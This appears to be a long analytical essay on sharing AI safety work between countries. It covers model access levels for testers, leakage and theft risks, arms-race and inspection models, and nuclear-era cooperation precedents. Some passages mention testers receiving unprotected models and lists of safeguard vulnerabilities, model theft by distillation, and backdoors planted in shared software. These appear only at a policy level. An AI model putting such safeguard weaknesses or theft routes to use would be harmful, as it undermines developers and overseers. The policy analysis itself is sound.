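# Sharing AI Safety Work Across Borders: What It Reveals and What It Gives Away

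## What is shared, what can leak and who decides

Countries cooperate on AI safety by sharing research, test methods, warnings about failures and access to AI systems, so that they can assess and reduce the dangers of those systems. Much of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2023 governments began to set up safety institutes to test them. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. Cooperation teaches each side about the other's models, methods and risks. It can also cause leakage, in which a partner gains capability or sensitive information that the parties did not mean to share.

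A safety institute in one country might ask a developer in another for three weeks with an unreleased model, including access to its internals as well as its answers. Early access is not unusual. OpenAI has said that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The model took just over five hours to complete the institute's hardest simulated attack on a company network, which had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers often limit outside testers to asking a model questions and reading its answers.

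Three weeks would be longer than many testers get. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But three weeks is only 15 business days, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with that little time to find the obvious weaknesses using tools they already have. Designing new tests, or repeating ones that failed, usually takes longer.

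### What lies behind the answers

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers and produces a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The weights are the learned numbers that determine this calculation, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. A gradient is a set of numbers, one for each weight, that show how much a measure of the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training consists largely of computing gradients and adjusting the weights accordingly.

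The raw scores for the next token are its logits. If token *i* has the logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, the usual rule for turning scores into output probabilities is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Testers mostly work with the logarithms of these values, the log-probabilities. Their use is easy to see with a made-up case. Say a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only text needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of meeting that answer even once. A tester who sees the probabilities can multiply them along the tokens of the answer and get the figure from a single pass. This works only for a wording the tester has thought of, which is a real limit, since a model can phrase the same dangerous thing in a great many ways.

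A model's internals are its weights, activations, gradients and output probabilities. Testers distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations. With white-box access, they see all the internals and can fine-tune the model (train it further) in whatever way the test requires.

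The boundaries between these access levels are less settled than their names suggest. Charnock and colleagues already allow fine-tuning on the tester's own data at the grey-box level. Training data and internal documents are harder to classify. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) puts them in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) counts them as part of white-box access. If an institute asks only for "white-box access", it is therefore unclear whether the request covers the developer's training data and internal documents.

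At least one developer has published an account of what it gave a foreign government's testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected, details of the safeguards' architecture with their documented vulnerabilities, and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether an exchange is harmful. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied non-public tooling and safeguard details. Anthropic's list does not include weights, activations or gradients. By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, an unprotected model still counts as black-box access and classifier scores count as grey-box, so the British testers had only limited access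 to the model's internals. The documents were arguably more sensitive than the model access, because a list of known weaknesses is useful even to an attacker who has no special access to the model.

### What travels with the things shared

Countries share access to models, papers, test methods, incident reports and staff, and each can expose different information.

A safety paper may contain a capability externality, a side effect of safety research that improves a model's general ability. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and improves its performance as well as its safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) also uses this example.

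Sharing test methods can reveal secrets of the tester's own country. Testing whether a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons draws on sensitive knowledge about those weapons, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a study of AI-driven attacks on a country's digital infrastructure may need a detailed description of that infrastructure. Tests also involve elicitation, which means drawing the best performance out of a model with techniques such as prompts, tools and surrounding software that lets it work through long tasks. Such software can markedly improve performance without changing the model, so a partner that learns a good technique gets more out of the models it already has.

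Incident reports can also expose weaknesses, although they seem harmless by comparison. Countries could make some progress on sharing them by agreeing on what counts as an incident and who should be told. Public databases draw on news articles, so they can miss incidents that developers keep to themselves, which may matter as much. A report on one of these is most useful when it explains exactly what went wrong, but until someone fixes the fault, readers can also use that explanation to exploit it.

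People also share tacit knowledge, the know-how they carry with them and pass on by working together. AISI's partnership agreement with its American counterpart provides for transfers of expert staff as well as joint tests and shared model access. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally take what they learned at one to the next. Knowledge can spread in these ways without any file crossing a border. US law addresses such cases by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

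Developers most fear losing the model itself or the knowledge needed to build it. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute with Google's funding, distinguish these two losses. In model theft, the thief gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. In capability reconstruction, the thief learns enough about the training methods and data to build something similar. States and commercial competitors have reason to attempt both. A copied model becomes outdated as newer ones appear, but a training method may still be useful for the next generation. The value of either depends on lead time, the number of months a follower would need to match the leader without help. A follower that would have caught up in six months anyway gains at most six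 months from the theft.

The same report rates how much different kinds of access contribute to each danger. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism, without which the compromise would be much harder; "low" means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent.

| What the tester can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and outputs | Medium | Low | Low |
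| Internals, read-only | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements drawn from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They concern private evaluators and independent researchers, so they apply only loosely to a foreign government's institute, which may guard secrets better than a small firm does but also answers to another state. In the table, even access limited to questions and outputs carries a medium risk of model theft, because distillation needs nothing else. This contradicts the common assumption that danger begins only with access to a model's internals.

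### Working in parallel and working together

How many of these risks arise depends on the form of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue agreed goals separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue shared goals jointly. "Cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking any joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the US and UK institutes. They concede that scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction is useful here because governments can coordinate without giving anyone access to a model. The three-week request is for a demanding form of collaboration.

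Allies choose to share different amounts. AISI's arrangement with the United States extends to models and people. Its May 2026 agreement with the Australian institute is more limited, and AISI describes it as covering best practices in evaluation and the sharing of research findings.

### Who can say yes, and who can say no

The developer owns the model and is the first to decide who gets access. AISI has no legal power to compel access and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress. Changing that would take legislation. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Access in the US also began by agreement. In 2024 NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, announced memoranda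 of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI covering major new models before and after release. The EU has moved closer to requiring access. Its code of practice commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves open what counts as appropriate.

A developer's consent is not enough if its home government objects. In 2026 the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and in September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported.

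Universities decide on much of the scientific exchange, often for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics, such as a colleague abroad knowing something useful. Under national guidance, researchers are typically expected to consider whether others could misuse their results and whether a partner has military links. Researchers may also have to check names against sanctions lists and consult the US Commerce Control List of items subject to export controls. Bucknall and colleagues find these checks too general because few of them address the specifics of a given technology. A professor could pass every check and still publish a method that makes models more capable.

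### Allies, rivals and the developer's own interests

A home government would have different reasons to hesitate over the same request from an ally's institute and from a rival's. With an ally, it usually worries more that the ally will store the material carelessly, or that someone will steal an evaluator's credentials, than that the ally will turn the model against it. It may also want to delay sharing. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a US official explained the September request by saying Washington wanted to review new models and secure American systems before partners received them. That reason would no longer apply once the review was complete.

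When the partner is a rival, the concern is the partner itself. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks. Joint safety work may advance the global frontier of dangerous capabilities, which could be a reason to avoid some research even alone. It may help the rival more than it helps the leader. It may expose information about other strategic technologies, as in the infrastructure example above. And it may give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. The rival's relative gain is the main difference between this case and the first. An American government could find an improvement unacceptable in a Chinese laboratory that it would welcome in a British one, no matter how much safety knowledge came with it. Delay does little to solve that problem unless the lead is short and the information soon loses its value.

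A developer's interests can differ from its government's in both cases. A company wants to keep its architecture and training data from every competitor, including domestic ones whose success may not worry its government. But it may be eager to let foreign specialists test an unprotected model, because their findings help it fix its safeguards before launch. Its government may prefer that no other state learn what the model can do until the government's own networks are ready. A developer may therefore refuse a request that its government would allow, or welcome one that its government wants to stop, so it isn't safe to assume that either speaks for the other.

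Deeper access to a system's internals, as in the three-week request, supports more confident findings but also brings the tester closer to what the developer is protecting. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of AI auditing, argues that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. But insight and leakage need not grow at the same rate. Log-probabilities might improve a measurement a good deal while giving away little, whereas a folder of training documents might give away a lot and barely improve the measurement. A decision on the request therefore depends on how much insight each further step of access adds and how much more leakage it risks.

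## What theory says about sharing between rivals

Arms treaty negotiators have long faced the same kind of decision. An inspector who sees enough of a military base to confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem formally. The model is about weapons, not AI, but it gives an exact condition for when two rivals can agree on how much to show each other.

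### How much inspection two rivals can agree on

In the model, two states bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. One might arm, and the other might inspect it. In each round, the inspecting state can make a peaceful offer or take costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The other state can open itself to inspection or stay closed, and it can still arm in secret after accepting an offer. A secret effort succeeds within the round with probability λ. Inspectors or spies notice the effort with probability τ, which rises as the state opens up. A state that has finished arming wants its rival to know, so the rival learns of cheating in any one round with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Inspectors can miss cheating but never raise a false alarm.

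A deal with inspections has to meet two requirements. Detection must be likely enough that cheating does not pay, which sets a lower limit, τ<sub>min</sub>. But inspections also reveal things that would be useful in a war, and past some point the inspecting state would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. This sets an upper limit, τ<sub>max</sub>. When spying alone can't reach the lower limit, a deal exists only if

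τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose, in a one-round version with invented numbers, that the inspected state gets 15 from keeping the deal, 30 from cheating unnoticed and 5 from cheating and being caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, cheating is worth 30(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 30 − 25*p* on average. The inspected state therefore gains nothing by cheating if *p* is at least 0.6. The inspecting state gets 50 from keeping the deal. Breaking it and attacking would bring 38, plus 15*p* for what the inspectors have learned, so it gains nothing by attacking if *p* is at most 0.8. The two states can therefore agree on any level of inspection that catches between 60% and 80% of cheating.

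Suppose the same inspections give away twice as much, so that attacking brings 38 + 30*p*. The upper limit falls to 0.4, but inspectors still need to catch 60% of cheating, so no level of inspection works, even though neither side is more tempted to cheat than before.

If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however great the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could allow enough access to make cheating pointless. Distrust can prevent an agreement only when the places inspectors need to see also hold other secrets.

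Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes and also protected him personally. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the dockyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

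Together with the Cold War, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how much arming took place in settings where the problem arose at least sometimes, not how much the problem caused. There is also some risk of wrongly blaming the problem for failed negotiations, since officials involved in them usually leave many memos expressing worry about secrets.

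In theory, AI looks like a hard case between rivals. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that inspections must be more intrusive when what is being limited is small, quick to produce at many sites or hard to tell from its civilian counterpart, so they expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. An AI model's weights are a file, and they may sit in the same data centre as the training code and the customers' data. An ally's safety institute has much less to gain than a rival from exploiting what it sees, so the upper limit on access is higher, and a request for three weeks with an AI model's internals might fall well below it.

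A third party could ease the problem by inspecting the state and reporting only whether it was complying, but both sides would have to trust that party, which is difficult after what happened in Iraq. Better sensors could also help by allowing more monitoring from outside, and the problem is smaller in open societies because they are easier to monitor.

The model fits AI safety imperfectly because its inspectors check a promise whose content everyone understands. A safety institute often wants to find out what an AI system can do, which even the developer may not know. There is then no obvious τ<sub>min</sub>, because nobody can say in advance how much access would be enough.

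### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

Inspection can also fail even if no secrets leak, because knowing accurately how far the other has got may make each side less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studied this with a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team in the race has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects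 who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *es* = Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake is Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. In a close race Δ is tiny, and the leader takes almost no precautions.

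If each team knows only its own capability, it can't react to a rival close behind. With two teams, one with capability *x* chooses safety *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk, but since the stronger team wins, the outcome is dangerous only if both are weak. As µ grows, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ², whereas the chance that the two teams are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. Finally, if the teams don't know their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, µ/2*e* or 1, whichever is lower.

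Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and weight of skill | Teams know nothing | Each knows only itself | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Between bitter rivals, openness about capabilities raises the danger, nearly tripling it when skill matters a great deal. But in the last row, where enmity is lower and corner-cutting counts for more, two teams that know each other's capabilities are safer than two that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, though their summary says more simply that danger increases with knowledge. They also suggest that building trust, sharing technology or merging projects would lower enmity, which reduces the danger in every version of the race. Secrecy can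 make that trust harder to build.

Sharing test results with a rival corresponds to a move from the third column to the fourth. A domestic evaluation could produce the move from the second column to the third, since it tells a developer what its own model can do. In the theoretical model that move is harmful too, but I doubt anyone running a laboratory would accept advice to avoid such evaluations. The result depends on assuming that each team knows exactly how safe its work is. A real developer that doesn't know what its model can do doesn't know which precautions it needs.

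### What changes when luck plays a part

The argument about close races assumes that the team with the highest score wins for certain. Even the smallest cut in safety can then decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption and kept most of the rest. In their version, state *i*, whose score is *k<sub>i</sub>*, beats state *j* with probability

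exp(*mk<sub>i</sub>*) / [exp(*mk<sub>i</sub>*) + exp(*mk<sub>j</sub>*)].

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as *m* becomes very large, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety to get ahead. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 88% if *m* is 20. When *m* is low, a state accepts a good deal of extra danger for a very small increase in its chance of winning.

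This changes the effect of openness. Two states that know they are close still have a reason to cut corners, but that reason weakens quickly as luck matters more. Under secrecy, a state that suspects it is weak keeps gambling, and luck now gives it a better chance of winning. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

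The number 6 comes from one chart, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, and has no special meaning for AI. For those values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which cover the extreme case where the better performer always wins, give about a 49.5% chance of disaster with either kind of information. The general result is more useful than the threshold. Openness helps early in a race or in a new field, where nobody knows which efforts will pay off, but it can do harm near the end, when a small lead is likely to be decisive.

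Which of these describes AI is a matter of judgement. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, and they warned that hype about rapid progress could make states take needless risks. A government that now believes transformative AI is near would set *m* higher and reach the opposite conclusion about openness from the same equations. The model uses the same *m* for both states, although real governments surely disagree about it.

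The paper also gives historical examples. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Credible openness might have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, set off the space race.

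These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and the missile case fits the mathematics loosely. States in the model may not know their rival's position, but they know the true odds and never believe a lie. Without verified information, real rivals may hold false beliefs, which can be worse than ignorance, so the case for such information is, if anything, stronger than the model suggests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then consider the case where the loser's carelessness can also cause harm. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each bears the consequences of the other's choices and gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer precautions. This seems closer to AI development than a race in which only the winner can cause harm. It also gives the leading country a reason to care how safely the follower works, even if it expects to stay ahead.

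### Safer technology, bolder use

That concern may not justify giving the follower whatever safety knowledge the leader has, because states with better safety knowledge might take more risks, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), examines this effect, which economists call risk compensation.

In the model, two states learn about a technology over time, moving through three levels of knowledge. In each round they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they know how to build or, at the second level, deploy a weaker version that they understand better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of disaster, which hurts both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without danger. Disaster is worse for each state than losing, but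 losing still hurts, and how much it hurts again represents enmity. The analysis assumes that the rivals settle into the safest pattern of behaviour that neither would want to abandon.

Safety research helps directly by lowering the chance that the powerful version causes a disaster when someone uses it. But a state that was holding back may now decide the powerful version is worth the risk, and its rival then has to decide whether to follow.

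The size of the effect is easiest to see when both states are at the second stage. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) and each state has a one-in-four chance per round of reaching the safe level. The weaker version succeeds 45% of the time, fails harmlessly 50% and causes a disaster 5%. The powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time.

If the powerful version has a 25% chance of disaster, both states choose the weaker one, and the equations give about a 9% chance that the race ends in disaster. If shared research cuts the danger of the powerful version from 25% to 18%, both states switch to it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 19%. The research would have to cut the danger of the powerful version to below about 8% to make the world safer than it was before the research was shared.

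The case for sharing a partial safety improvement can be stronger between enemies than between states on tolerable terms. Bitter rivals may already be using the most powerful version they have, in which case safety research reduces the danger without making them less cautious. Moderate rivals have been more cautious, and may respond to the improvement by taking more risk, which offsets its benefit. Even so, more enmity never lowers the overall risk in the model. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety improvement until it reduces the danger substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it.

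I think this result counts much more against sharing partial fixes that make a dangerous system look usable than against sharing warnings. The model assumes that both states know exactly how dangerous each version is, but real states don't, and much of what a safety institute produces is evidence that a system is more dangerous than it seemed. By the model's logic, such a warning should make a rival more cautious, because it raises the estimated risk of deployment.

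According to the same paper, helping a rival catch up can reduce the danger or increase it. A laggard with a workable but dangerous technology may gamble on it because it expects to lose otherwise. If enmity is high, letting the laggard catch up can reduce the danger, since it can then compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it tends to wait while it is behind and take risks only once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading this as advice to narrow or widen the gap between great powers, and say that reducing enmity or dissuading both sides from deployment may work better.

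A leader can also share its work in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one particular technology. The pact can enforce itself, because a laggard that breaks its word stops receiving anything. The leader therefore gives discoveries away deliberately, as the laggard's reason to comply, rather than as an accidental loss to minimise.

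### Sorting research areas by risk

None of these models distinguishes between a paper on interpretability, a test for bioweapons knowledge and a shared procedure for reporting accidents. A ministry deciding whether to approve a particular project needs more detail. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of work (verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations) against their four risks: advancing the global frontier, helping the rival more, exposing other secrets and giving openings for sabotage. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. The areas are worth taking one at a time because the same label can cover projects with quite different risks.

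Verification methods let one party check another's claims about its AI, such as how much computing power it used in training. Better methods do little to make anyone's models more capable, and both sides need methods that the other will accept, so neither gains much advantage over the other. The risk of exposing secrets arises mainly when someone uses a method on a real system, and researchers can develop it on small or public models first. Sabotage is harder to rule out, since a rival that helps design a method may know how to defeat it. Each side would therefore want to examine the design and build its own copy.

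Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for testing a model before release or responding to an accident. An agreement between two governments on whom to call doesn't improve anyone's model. Protocols are also mostly text, and a document can't carry a hidden program into a laboratory. A very detailed protocol might still reveal which failures a developer has already encountered. The greater danger is probably that the parties, to avoid revealing this, will agree on something too vague to be useful.

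Sharing infrastructure, meaning the software and other technical systems that several parties rely on, carries more serious risks. Shared code runs on each side's own machines, so a hostile partner could use it to compromise them in ways that a document doesn't allow. Shared testing software that improves a model's performance may also advance the state of the art and the rival's own models. Making the code public lets anyone inspect it, which reduces the security risk but not the risk of advancing capabilities.

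Evaluations vary the most. Any joint test can pass on elicitation techniques, and in the weapons tests that worry Bucknall and colleagues, the questions alone may show which steps a government's experts consider difficult. But a test of whether a chatbot flatters its users involves no weapons knowledge, and it would make little sense to refuse it because it belongs to the same area. Evaluations in particular should probably be rated project by project.

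Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation in each area, not the benefits, so a low risk rating isn't yet a reason to go ahead. Two rivals could agree on a harmless protocol and learn almost nothing. A joint evaluation might be the most dangerous item on the list but also the one that reveals a shared problem in time to fix it.

Much contact between rivals happens before they have a project to rate. Guest and Williams (2024) consider what participants in informal dialogues about advanced AI can discuss without leaking sensitive information. Talk is easier to confine to published material than joint work is, and a speaker can decline to answer. But an expert who asks a very precise question about one training method reveals something about what is happening at home, and an agenda agreed in advance does little to prevent that.

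### Is safety research separate from capability?

The sorting depends on the assumption that safety can be improved without also improving capability. If the two can't be separated, then sharing safety work with a rival means sharing capability. Ren and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence on this in *Safetywashing*. For a range of language models, they combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single score for general capability, then measured how closely safety benchmark results followed that score.

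Scores on many safety tests closely followed models' general capability. Stronger models tended to do better on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, for example, whether or not anyone had worked on those qualities in particular. Some other tests showed a weaker link. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models did worse from a safety standpoint, since they knew more that could help an attacker. These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models and benchmarks could give different correlations.

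A high correlation shows that a benchmark score rises along with general ability. It doesn't measure capability externalities, because a technique invented to raise the score might not make a model more capable in other ways. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to apply the technique to one copy of a model, leave another copy alone and compare the two on tests unrelated to safety. A benchmark with a low correlation could still contain questions that a government would never show a rival.

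The study does undermine the use of the word "safety" to decide which joint projects to approve. A reviewer who approves a project because it aims to raise scores on a safety benchmark may be approving ordinary capability research. The comparison between the two copies would be a better test, and it need not cost much for a modest fine-tuning method.

### What the numbers leave out

The race models could settle some of these arguments if anyone knew the right values to put into them. But there is no agreed way to measure enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1, or to say how decisive a six-month lead would be. Within the plausible range of values, telling a rival how far you have got can either reduce the danger or increase it, so a government that already favours secrecy or openness can find values to support its preference.

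Some omissions matter more than the missing values. The race models treat each country as a single decision-maker, whereas a developer may want testing that its government would rather delay. They also assume that information is free, accurate and complete. In a real exchange, a rival might learn that a model is dangerous without learning how its developer built it, or the reverse, and the comparison between private and public knowledge cannot distinguish these cases. Coe and Vaynman's model comes closest, since its inspections can reveal more or less for the same level of assurance, but someone still has to supply the rate at which secrets escape.

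Expert judgement has a similar gap. A specialist can correctly describe how shared software might carry a backdoor, or how a bioweapons test might reveal a secret, but this doesn't show how often either happens, or whether the partner could have learned the same thing from a paper published the following month. Answering those questions would take records of past exchanges, including those where nothing went wrong.

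## What nuclear and space cooperation shows

In work on nuclear weapons and rockets, rival states have shared safety devices, measured each other's explosions and helped explain each other's accidents. In several cases, participants or official inquiries later described what passed between the states.

### Locks for a rival's bombs

A Permissive Action Link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that stops anyone without the code, such as a rogue officer or a thief, from arming it. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. The Americans had their own reason to make Soviet weapons safer, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as disastrous for them as a deliberate one. Bucknall and colleagues treat the episode as a precedent for AI and note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information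 about weapons.

A state that leads in safety technology may well want its rival to have it too. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the technology's complexity affects whether the state can pass it on. For a simple device, sharing the basic idea can be enough. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch could interrupt the arming of a weapon, they could design one for their own bombs without showing it to the Americans. A complex device has to fit a particular weapon, and much of the skill of fitting it is tacit knowledge. Specialists from both sides then have to work closely together and learn about each other's weapons, and rivals seldom trust each other enough to do that.

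China's experience is consistent with Ding's argument but doesn't prove it. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a visit to the Chinese test site in the early 1980s by Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew brought home a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. PALs had become more elaborate since the 1960s, as Ding's argument requires, but the department's stated reason was legal, and ordinary distrust would have led to the same refusal. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China had obtained help with PALs from Russia, in which case the U.S. refusal had not stopped China from getting help.

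Other safety features depend on the design of the whole weapon, so nobody can add them afterwards. One of these is one-point safety, which means that if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point, no significant nuclear explosion follows. The Los Alamos scientists concluded in 1994 that Chinese weapons apparently lacked it, which worried the Americans. The scientists' Chinese counterparts were keen to work on weapon safety, but weapon design was the subject the Americans could least easily discuss, and Washington confined the early cooperation to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material.

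AI safety has equivalents of both. A rule that an AI agent must get human approval before it copies itself to another computer is easy to explain to a rival. A training method that makes the agent reliably obey the rule is much harder to share and may reveal a lot about how the developer trains its models.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, equal to about 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty came into force only in 1990, largely because the two governments disagreed about how to check compliance.

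The Soviet Union favoured seismometers, which can record an explosion from thousands of miles away and require no site visit. But the US government believed that their yield estimates could be wrong by as much as 100%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. If that means a factor of two either way, a reading of 150 kilotons could come from a lawful test of 75 kilotons or a flagrantly unlawful one of 300.

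American officials wanted to use the hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave close to the bomb. The journal article *Test ban compliance* explains that technicians lower a cable into a separate hole, roughly 50 feet from the one that holds the device. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, starting near the bomb and moving towards the surface. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster, and a formula converts the speed into a yield.

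The better measurement therefore required much more access, because a rival's technicians had to enter a secret test site and place sensors within yards of a nuclear device. Soviet officials agreed in 1987 to reconsider their opposition if someone could show that the method was "non-intrusive", meaning that it revealed the bomb's yield but nothing about its construction or composition. Some American officials were nearly as uneasy about Soviet visitors in Nevada.

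The two governments decided to try both methods on real explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side set off a device at its own test site while the other measured it. On 17 August, the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said the aim was to agree on verification measures that would allow ratification of the 1974 treaty and a companion treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviet explosion was due four weeks later at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The experiment gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

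Negotiators wrote 105 pages of rules. The 45 Soviet specialists in Nevada had to stay in the settlement of Mercury whenever the Americans ran their own tests. An orange plastic fence kept Americans out of the Soviet trailer camp unless they were invited in, and another protected the cables running to the bomb. Each side could search the other's baggage. The United States set off the Nevada explosion only to demonstrate the measurements, so the visitors did not observe a test that its weapons programme needed.

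Within those rules, the two sides exchanged rock cores from their test areas and data on five past explosions each, including the yields. This would help both sides adjust their seismic estimates. Troy Wade, a senior Energy Department official, said the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before.

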